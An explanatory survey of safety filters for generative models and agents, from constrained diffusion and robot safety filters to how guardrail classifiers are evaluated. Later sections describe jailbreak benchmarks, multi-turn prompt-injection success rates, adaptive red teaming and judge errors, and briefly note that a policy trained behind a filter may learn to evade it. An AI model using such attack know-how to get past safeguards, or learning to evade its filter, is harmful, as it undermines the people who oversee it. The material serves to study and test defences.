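Search can use a rule that provides no gradient, such as a program that counts notes, because it only needs the rule's result. *Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion* (Huang et al., 2024) applies search to a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a piece of music over many steps. At each step, the method draws several candidates for the next state, predicts the finished piece from each, and keeps the candidate whose predicted piece best fits the rule.

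The medication assistant could similarly draw eight continuations after each sentence, complete each one, and ask the pharmacist or a slow but accurate judge for a verdict. All eight will fail only 0.4% of the time if half of continuations lead to violations, but 92% of the time if 99% do. When all eight fail, the assistant has no basis for choosing among them, because the verdicts are only yes or no. The search also multiplies the work at every step, and a completion that looked acceptable during the search may differ from what the assistant goes on to write.

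### Moving each output into the permitted set

When the permitted outputs form a known region of numbers, a developer can change the output so that it always falls inside. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, did this for robot arms. Their policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action over a series of small steps. The permitted region has flat sides, each defined by an inequality a·z ≤ b, where z is the current point. If the model proposes a step d towards a side, the largest fraction of the step that fits is

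α = (b − a·z) / (a·d).

ActSafeGuard calculates α for every side that the step approaches and uses the smallest value. If that value is at least 1, the method leaves the step unchanged. Otherwise, it shortens the step to end at the boundary. If the starting point is inside the region, every later point is too.

Dosing software could use the same method to choose morning and evening doses that total at most 40 mg. Suppose the current point is 10 mg and 10 mg, and the model proposes adding 20 mg to the morning dose and 10 mg to the evening dose. Only 20 mg of the proposed 30 mg fits under the limit, so α is 2/3 and the result is about 23.3 mg in the morning and 16.7 mg in the evening.

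The calculation also has a useful gradient. Once a step reaches the boundary, making it longer doesn't change the result, but changing its direction moves the result along the boundary. If the model had proposed adding 10 mg in the morning and 20 mg in the evening, the result would have been 16.7 mg and 23.3 mg. The model can therefore learn during training which permitted combination works best.

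To test how much this gradient matters, Ma and colleagues trained another version that treated α as a constant when calculating gradients. When a step is shortened, that version can propose a longer one, even though the safeguard will cut off the extra length. The table gives success rates in simulation for the π₀.₅ robot policy.

| Method | Placing a shoe, position and speed limits | Placing a cup, position limits |
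|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training, clipping afterwards | 90% | 92% |
| Enforcement in training, no gradient through α | 3% | 95% |
| Enforcement in training, full gradient | 98% | 97% |

All the methods with enforcement kept every step within the limits. The fall from 98% to 3% shows that training with the wrong gradient can be disastrous, but the benefit over correcting the output afterwards is much smaller, since ordinary training followed by clipping reached 90% on the same task. Across four tasks with position and speed limits, ActSafeGuard's average success rate was 81.5%, compared with 76.75% for clipping. With another robot policy, Fast-WAM, the averages were 83% and 81.75%.

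Training only on compliant examples was not enough to keep the robots within the limits. Ma and colleagues set the limits from the extreme values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration complied. Without enforcement, the π₀.₅ policy stayed within the position limits in only 51% of steps, and Fast-WAM in 23%. Some of these violations may have been small, since the limits allowed nothing beyond the range of the demonstrations.

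### Tightening the limit during generation

ActSafeGuard has to start inside the permitted region, but the initial noise in a diffusion model usually falls outside it. Gadginmath and colleagues start with a looser limit and tighten it as the model refines the output. They define the permitted region with a barrier function h(z), which is zero or positive inside and negative outside, and add a relaxation ε that shrinks to zero by the final step.

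Suppose the total dose must be at most 40 mg, so h is 40 minus the total. If the initial noise corresponds to a total of 100 mg, h is −60, and an ε of 60 makes the starting point just permissible. Halfway through, ε is 30 and the limit is 70 mg. At the end it is 40 mg. At each step, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies

Hₙₑₓₜ ≥ (1 − αΔt)H,

where H = h + ε, Δt is the size of the time step, and α now controls how quickly H may fall. If αΔt is at most 1, a value of H that starts at zero or above can never become negative. Since ε is zero at the end, the final output must satisfy h ≥ 0.

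Making most of the correction early also helps to preserve the model's usual outputs. Gadginmath and colleagues prove a bound on how far the method shifts the distribution of outputs. Each correction contributes its squared size divided by the squared noise level to this bound, so the same correction contributes four times as much once the noise level has halved.

The proof assumes that each correction satisfies the inequality exactly, but the algorithm uses a straight-line approximation to h because the exact inequality is hard to solve for a general function. The error shrinks with smaller steps, but the researchers don't prove a limit on how much it can accumulate, so the theorem doesn't fully guarantee the algorithm's output.

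In the experiments, every final sample satisfied its constraint. For a robot pushing a block, the ordinary policy exceeded a limit on jerky movement an average of 14 times per episode, while the corrected policy never did. Both earned an average reward of 0.92. The correction increased the time needed to generate each sequence of actions from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

The method also requires the barrier to apply to the same quantities that the model generates. Many image generators work on a compressed representation and then decode it into pixels. When Gadginmath and colleagues tried to constrain the pixels in such a model's output, the decoder introduced errors and the finished images no longer met the constraint exactly.

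Exact enforcement needs a formal statement of the rule because the calculation has to determine where the permitted region ends. Gadginmath and colleagues used neural network classifiers as barriers for image content they couldn't define by formula. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the method didn't correct those images. Exact enforcement based on the medication filter would also leave "Most people find they can manage without it after a while" uncorrected, because the filter already accepts it.

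A formal rule can also leave out something important, as a general maximum dose of ibuprofen does for patients on warfarin.

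## Filters that predict a violation and substitute a safe action

Even a complete rule, enforced exactly on each output, can fail to prevent violations, because an action that breaks nothing now can make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a shopping agent must bring a cart under a $50 budget and can remove only two items before checkout. The cart holds items costing $30, $30, $25 and $5. Removing the $5 item lowers the total, so a filter that judges this action alone would probably accept it. But the agent can then remove only one more item, so the lowest total it can reach is $55.

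Blocking a bad action may not be safe either. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at high speed. The medication assistant could do similar harm by refusing to answer a patient whose face is swelling.

### A monitor, a fallback and a rule for switching

Control engineers use "safety filter" for a system that looks ahead and can take over. It has three parts:

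- a monitor, which estimates whether the system could still avoid failure after a proposed action;
- a fallback policy, which chooses actions only to avoid failure;
- an intervention rule, which decides when the fallback replaces the task policy (the one doing the ordinary job).

The simplest rule runs the proposed action if the monitor accepts it and the fallback's action otherwise.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes an early filter for learning systems. At each step, the filter searches for a backup plan that ends in a set of states known to be safe. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the one the learning algorithm proposed, so a safe proposal goes through unchanged. If the search finds no new plan, the system follows the previous one. The filter keeps the system safe with a chosen probability, relying on a statistical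 model of how the system behaves. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train with the filter in place.

### The worst future margin

The monitor can also use a value computed in advance. Let m(s) be the margin of state s, which is negative if the system has failed and positive otherwise. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if the controller responds as well as possible and outside disturbances are as bad as possible within stated limits:

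V(s) = max over policies of min over disturbances of min over t ≥ 0 of m(sₜ).

The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest after the next step, so V satisfies

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a and disturbance d. If V(s) is zero or more, some policy can avoid failure forever. If it is negative, the worst disturbances can force a failure whatever the controller does.

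For example, a robot stands in a corridor of five cells, with a pit in cell 0 and a wall beyond cell 4. At each step it can stay or move one cell either way, and then a gust may push it towards the pit, by up to two cells if it started the step in cell 1 or 2 and up to one cell if it started in cell 3 or 4. The margin is −1 in the pit and otherwise equals the distance to the pit in cells. Repeatedly applying the recursion to every cell, starting from the margins, gives V once the values stop changing.

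| | Cell 0 (pit) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After one update | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After two updates | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

A third update changes nothing. From cell 1, the robot's best move takes it to cell 2, but the strongest gust then pushes it into the pit. From cell 2, the robot ends up in the pit one step later. From cell 3, a move away from the pit cancels the gust, so the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

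Suppose the task policy proposes moving from cell 4 to cell 3. A gust could carry the robot on to cell 2, where V is negative, so the filter substitutes a move towards the wall. A filter that only checked whether the next cell could be the pit would allow the move to cell 3.

This worst-case standard is strict. If all gust strengths were equally likely, a robot in cell 2 that always moved away from the pit would fall into it only a third of the time. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) defend planning for the worst case by pointing out that engineers certify elevators for all loads up to a limit, not just 95% of them.

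### Learning the value by playing against an adversary

The corridor needs a table of five values. A four-legged robot in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments has 36 state variables, so a table with even ten settings for each would need 10³⁶ values. They report that exact methods can handle only five or six variables.

They therefore trained three neural networks in simulation. A controller tries to keep the robot from falling, an adversary pushes the robot, and a critic estimates the safety value. The recursion provides the critic's training target after each simulated step. The controller learns to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary learns to lower it. This resembles self-play between language models, except that the adversary applies physical forces instead of writing prompts.

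The simulation can't run forever, so the controller has to reach a stable stance within H steps without falling first. If r(s) is zero or more in a stable stance and negative elsewhere, the recursion becomes

Vₖ(s) = min{ m(s), max{ r(s), max over a of min over d of Vₖ₊₁(s′) } },

where k counts the steps and the final value is min{r(s), m(s)}. The inner maximum allows the robot to reach the stance now or later, and the outer minimum makes any earlier fall count as a loss.

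Requiring a stable stance matters most when the prediction horizon is short. With this requirement, the filter prevented every fall in simulation even with a horizon of ten steps, although it intervened more often than with longer horizons. A version that only required the robot not to fall within the horizon became less safe as the horizon shrank, because it accepted actions that led to a fall just after the horizon ended.

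In use, the filter runs one simulation before it accepts an action. The simulated robot takes the proposed action, then follows the fallback policy while the adversary keeps pushing. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the real robot can take the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. One simulation is enough if the adversary is the worst possible, since a controller that withstands it would also withstand any other adversary.

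### Tests on real robots

The adversary could push with up to 50 newtons during training. The researchers then tugged a Spirit S40 robot as it walked, and separately sent it across irregular terrain absent from training. They counted a fall whenever any part other than a foot touched the ground.

| Controller | Tug runs without a fall | Single tugs withstood | Terrain runs without a fall | Time to cross terrain |
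|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |
| Filter using the critic's value | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| Filter using imagined matches | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |

Filtering with imagined matches prevented the most falls, but the robot took 2.5 times as long to cross the terrain as it did without a filter. Its three failed tug runs all involved forces above 50 newtons. The researchers warn against fine comparisons because they couldn't repeat identical tugs. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter avoided a fall in 8 of 10 runs and the manufacturer's controller did so in 7, so the filter's advantage over a good existing controller may be small.

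The filter did much worse in a simulated stress test. The researchers trained a new adversary to defeat the finished filter, and the robot then avoided falling in only 3% of 1,000 matches, compared with 84% to 89% under random pushes. Some of the starting positions may have been impossible to defend, but the result suggests that the original adversary had missed strong attacks. An imagined match against a weak adversary can make a dangerous action look safe. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues say the method shouldn't have sole control of a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

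### Recovery for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues transferred the approach to agents that read and write text. Their filter, ReGuard, uses a language model's encoding of recent observations and actions as the state. The margin is measured in the simulated world, for example as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart's total. One small model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, serves as both monitor and fallback. For each possible next token, it estimates the smallest margin that would follow. The monitor checks the sign of the estimate for the proposed action, and the fallback chooses the token with the highest estimate.

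ReGuard's recursion averages over possible next states instead of assuming an adversary picks the worst one, so the average can be good even when a rare next state is disastrous.

In the main test, an agent steered a simulated car past two obstacles by choosing left, right or straight at each step. When ReGuard steered throughout, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs. The figure was 85.2% for a controller given the car's exact position and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

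The researchers then added ReGuard to other language-model drivers and compared it with a Llama Guard-style detector trained to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a failure. Used alone, the detector stopped the car when it detected danger. This gave the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation let a moving car stop instantly. The car reached the goal no more often than it did without the detector.

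Adding a fallback to the detector barely helped. One fallback reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start, but it failed as a backup because the detector switched to it too late, like handing over control in cell 1 of the corridor. ReGuard reached the goal most often with every driver tested, probably because its monitor and fallback were trained together.

Its monitor still missed 44% of the actions from which its own fallback couldn't recover, although it wrongly flagged only about 1% of safe actions. The monitor's F1 score of 0.99 for judging whether states were safe doesn't reflect this serious weakness.

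The shopping task provides little evidence because the researchers tried only eight starting carts. The agent had to bring each cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts, while the small model without the special training succeeded with five.

In the third task, the filter advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard intervened only as needed, the crash rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver that ignored advice unless it sounded urgent. ReGuard adapted to the second driver by stressing the danger and writing the instruction in capitals. However, the researchers had put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to find a safe action.

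The medication assistant also affects the world through someone else's decisions. Training such a filter for it would require simulating how patients respond to advice and what then happens to their health. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators do not yet exist for many kinds of agent.

### Learning failures from images

Spilling the contents of a bag has no obvious margin, unlike exceeding a budget. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns the margin from labelled camera images. The method first trains a world model, which compresses images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how this state changes after each action. A classifier learns which latent states show a failure. Reinforcement learning then estimates the safety value from the world model's predictions,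 so the robot doesn't have to cause more real failures while it learns.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. During one attempt, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 starting arrangements, the filter reduced the share of attempts that knocked over a red block from 36% to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. A filter based on estimated risk reduced the share that knocked over a red block to 22%, but left 70% of attempts unfinished.

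The researchers also tested a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. The training data included 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. With a deliberately poor task policy, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and three of those four runs spilled only one sweet. With a good policy, one sweet fell in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter seems to have interfered little.

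A latent filter can predict only what its world model has learned. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right. That error is overcautious, but a filter whose world model was trained without examples of a particular hazard could treat dangerous states as safe.

The failure classifier also fixes the rule during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a user supply an image of the situation to avoid. For example, a robot sweeping a table might have to keep objects out of one area today and collect them there tomorrow. The filter compares the current state with the image and counts it as a failure if the two are similar enough. During training, randomly chosen images from the world model's data serve as constraints, so the filter can handle a new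 constraint without retraining.

The similarity threshold comes from pairs of states that a person has labelled as similar. With 99 such pairs and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the method sets the threshold so that 90 of them count as similar. Conformal prediction, the theory behind this, guarantees that on average at least 90% of new similar pairs will also count as similar, provided they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The guarantee covers recognising a failure but not predicting one. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned safety value and assume that its errors are small.

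### Training a policy behind the filter

One of Olukola and Rahimi's tutoring policies lost nearly all its reward when they added a filter only after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect filter in place avoids this loss. The paper's perfect filter replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which failure is avoidable, and the replacement keeps the system in that set.

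The result follows from treating the filter as part of the environment. Whatever the policy proposes, the system takes a safe action, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. The filter leaves every safe policy's actions unchanged, so the best safe policy still earns its usual reward. The highest possible reward with the filter is therefore the same as the highest reward among safe policies. If training with the filter finds a policy within ε of that reward, the policy and filter together form a safe policy within ε of the best one.

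The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. The environment's behaviour and rewards must stay the same over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The learning algorithm must converge in ordinary environments of this kind. The theorem compares the learned policy with the best safe policy, so an unsafe policy might still earn more. It gives no estimate of how long training will take.

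Oh and colleagues tested two such filters on a simulated car with two tasks. One simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other relied on a learned safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

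The policy still needs its filter after training. The filter replaces unsafe actions before they have any effect, so training doesn't penalise the policy for proposing them, and the policy may continue to do so. Removing the filter could then be dangerous, as it could after Ball and Haupt's training. If the filter is imperfect, the theorem no longer applies, and the policy may also learn to evade the filter.

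### Guarantees lost when the value is learned

If the safety value is exact, the fallback can avoid failure from any state with a value of zero or more, against every disturbance within the limits, and the filter can accept every action that keeps the system in such states. A learned value guarantees neither, because it can be negative for a safe state or positive for an unsafe one.

The training method can add an error of its own. Repeated updates of the original recursion may not settle on a single answer, so Pandya and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version. In its simplest form, this is

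V(s) = (1 − γ)m(s) + γ min{ m(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose the margin stays at 2 until an unavoidable failure with a value of −1. At n steps before the failure, V is 2 − 3γⁿ. With γ at 0.99, this becomes positive at 41 steps, so the monitor would accept a state from which failure was certain. The problem shrinks as γ approaches 1, and it matters little when failures develop within a few steps.

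A filter can restore the safety guarantee by simulating the fallback's plan, as Oh and colleagues' first filter does. It accepts an action only if the simulated plan reaches safety, so a poor fallback leads to unnecessary interventions instead of failures. But this requires a state known to be safe and an accurate simulator that accounts for every possible disturbance. Oh and colleagues had both for their simulated car. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for language-model agents, although they suggest that conformal prediction could provide a statistical one after training.

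## How filters are tested

Without a formal guarantee, a developer has to estimate a filter's error rates by testing it. This is difficult because violations are rare in ordinary use but common in most test sets.

### Base rates

Suppose 100 of every million exchanges break the rule, and a filter catches 95% of them. The table compares false-positive rates of 0.05% and 0.38%, the extra refusal rates Anthropic reported for two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The balanced test has equal numbers of violations and acceptable exchanges.

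| | 0.05% false positives | 0.38% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked per million exchanges | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate exchanges blocked per million | 500 | 3,800 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Even at the lower rate, about five in six blocked exchanges are legitimate. At the higher rate, the filter blocks 40 legitimate exchanges for each violation. The balanced test shows almost none of this difference because it contains few acceptable examples, and 0.38% of them is close to zero.

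F1 scores have the same problem. The filter with 0.05% false positives has an F1 of 0.97 on the balanced test and 0.27 on the million exchanges. Measuring accuracy on real traffic doesn't help either, since a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

If v is the share of exchanges that are violations, s the share of violations caught and a the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

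vs / (vs + (1 − v)a).

Half of the blocks in this example would be correct if the false positive rate were about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 legitimate exchanges.

### Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate

One filter can catch more violations than another simply because its threshold is lower. To compare two filters fairly, a developer scores a large sample of ordinary harmless traffic with each, sets the thresholds so that both flag the same share of it, and counts the violations each one catches.

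Comparisons of filters often don't adjust them to flag the same share of harmless traffic, though doing so can change which filter looks better. As an invented example, suppose filter A catches 95% of violations and flags 1% of harmless traffic, while filter B catches 88% and flags 0.05%. If A's threshold is raised until it also flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, it might catch only 80% of violations. B would then be the better choice for a service that can tolerate 500 mistaken blocks per million harmless requests.

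Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters in their default configurations on 1,445 prompts. The 1-billion-parameter LlamaGuard-3 was 59.9% accurate and the 8-billion-parameter version was 48.4% accurate, which Young takes as a sign that smaller filters may do better. But the smaller filter flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, while the larger one flagged under 3%. About 65% of the test prompts were harmful, which favours filters that flag more prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the two would have been about 61% and 60% accurate.

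Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large sample. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would flag an average of 5 in 10,000 harmless exchanges, but it could easily flag 2 or 9 by chance. A sample of a million would produce about 500 flags and an estimate within about 9% of the true rate.

### Measuring rare failures

Violations that get past the filter are even rarer, so a developer may test thousands of accepted outputs and find none. Let p be the true share of accepted outputs that break the rule. The probability that n independent outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

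p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If the developer finds no failures in 3,000 outputs, it can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million outputs with no failures, or 4.7 million with one. A pharmacist who took 30 seconds per output would need 25,000 hours to label three million. If the pharmacist also mistook one acceptable output in 10,000 for a violation, there would be 300 false alarms to check again.

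The outputs also have to be independent. A developer who draws 1,000 answers to each of 3,000 prompts has three million outputs, but if the filter's failures depend mainly on the prompt, they provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent outputs would. The sample must also come from the traffic the filter will face. Three million clean answers to questions about storing tablets would reveal very little about how the filter handles questions about stopping the medication.

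Attackers deliberately break this last condition. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past the filter. A test of three million random prompts would have a 74% chance of finding none of these, and ordinary users would hardly ever send one. An attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly and publish it for others to use. The 3/n bound covers only how often failures occur in the sampled traffic, and an attacker needs to find only one. For example, the story filter's failure rate was around 0.002% on ordinary text, but contractors could still beat it in under half an hour.

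### Fixed sets and unfamiliar attacks

Batalis (2026) proposes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that we read a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. A fixed benchmark measures how a system handles those particular prompts, which is enough to compare systems under the same conditions or to notice that a new version has become worse at something.

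*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ran the same attacks on four leading AI models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that the strongest have no jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone used a jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model.

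A benchmark can also measure the effect of attacks by testing the same hazards with and without them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, did this for 39 models and found that all of them scored worse under attack.

Published test prompts become less useful over time because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Young therefore wrote 145 new prompts, many of which put requests in a professional setting such as research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter on the public prompts, was 91.0% accurate on those but 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

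Those accuracies aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. Young's totals allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each filter caught. The last two columns below give ranges because the totals don't show how each filter classified the 10 new harmless prompts.

| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
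|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's decline is real and very large. LlamaGuard's accuracy halved mainly because the new set contained few harmless prompts, which it nearly always accepts. Young praises Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for losing the least accuracy, but the model also flagged about a third of harmless prompts. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes writing the harmful content it was supposed to detect.

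The study has other limits. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Young wrote the prompts in English, expecting them to be hard for filters, and tested each one once, with no surrounding conversation and no answer to judge. Some labels are debatable. In one example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database. A filter can't verify the claim, and a genuine supplier might ask the same thing. Young also acknowledges that the decline doesn't prove the filters had trained on the public prompts, since the new prompts are a different kind of text.

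Developers can test generalisation more systematically by holding out a whole class of attack. For example, a developer can train the filter on role-play and paraphrases, test it on translations, and then repeat the process with a different class held out each time. Splitting the attacks at random is a weaker test because translated versions of one request can end up in both the training and test sets, so the filter only has to recognise requests similar to those it trained on. A good result on held-out classes supports the claim that the filter can handle some kinds of attack it hasn't trained on. How far that claim extends depends on how different the classes are, and developers can only hold out classes that somebody has already thought of.

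Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private to guard against leaked prompts, and takes its attacks from public competitions. It reports the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon, but real attempts are not independent because an attacker can learn from each refusal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

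### Attackers who respond to the system

Cisco, which sells security products, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapts to each reply. The test covered 15 commercial models, with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
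|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking changes considerably, so a developer who chose a model by its single-prompt score could choose badly. Settings also matter. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco found no public benchmark or model documentation that reports this kind of difference, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

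Nova Micro's lower rate in conversations is odd, because an attacker with several turns could start with a prompt that works in a single turn. The two tests probably used different attacks, so the gaps probably reflect more than the effect of extra turns. Cisco tested the models themselves, and a filter that reads the whole conversation might stop many of these attacks.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) also argues against relying on single prompts. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question looks harmless on its own, and the purpose becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer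 at any point.

This standard is sensible, but it magnifies the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of acceptable answers and its errors are independent, it will fail nearly 10% of acceptable ten-turn conversations. A developer using the method therefore has to measure the grader's error rate over whole conversations.

An adaptive test lets the attacker study the filter's decisions, revise the attack and try again. Each successful attack proves that the filter has a flaw. If no attack succeeds, the developer learns only that an attacker with that method, budget and access failed. Access includes whether the attacker can see the filter's score, as the story filter's contractors could. The developer also has to run the search again after retraining the filter, because replaying the old attacks would show only that the filter had learned to block those.

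Paid human red teaming has similar limits. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final Constitutional Classifiers system without finding a universal jailbreak. Even if testers found such jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, this result would be compatible with an average of one every 580 hours. A government with a large team could also find one much faster.

In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an automated method that would match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters that ran from April to September and, by its own assessment, met the goal in October. If the result holds up, developers could repeat a demanding test after every retraining, which would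 be expensive with human testers.

### Rating the bypasses that testers find

A count of bypasses treats a trick that works for one question as equal to one that unlocks everything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale for rating them. It applies to bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

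| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large resources or special access | Anyone can look it up |

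The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most in this rating and limits how much the other scores can change it.

The comparison with existing tools is useful because a bypass that helps with something attackers can already buy adds little danger. But it makes ratings from different years hard to compare, since a bypass that scores 3 for capability gain today could score 0 once ordinary tools can do the same. A rating can also change suddenly if somebody publishes the method. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity scale, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar.

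### When the judge is unreliable

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model decide whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the decisions of four such models with human labels. Two of them, LlamaGuard-3 and Aegis-Guard, are guard models that developers can also use as filters.

The researchers gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, using five attack methods that ranged from asking directly to searching for text that the judge would score as harmful. People rated 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions in them wouldn't have worked.

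On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. Across the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% (guessing gives 50%). Combining the judges was no solution either, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

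These results apply to hard cases, though the paper's title rather obscures this. Before anyone labelled the answers, the researchers kept only those that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. A judge that correctly classified 900 obvious refusals but only 55 of 100 harder answers would be 95.5% accurate overall. Removing the obvious refusals may therefore explain much of the contrast with earlier studies, in which judges agreed closely with people.

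The hard cases still matter because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its answers. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, used up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, even if the model never complies.

To correct for harmless answers that the judge flagged as harmful, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Some published attacks may therefore be better at getting answers that judges wrongly flag than at getting harmful ones.

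The correction can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had accepted, so the study can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed. Precision is also uncertain, because the paper's figures conflict. Its counts of 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones would make 22% harmful, but it gives 22% as the harmless share.

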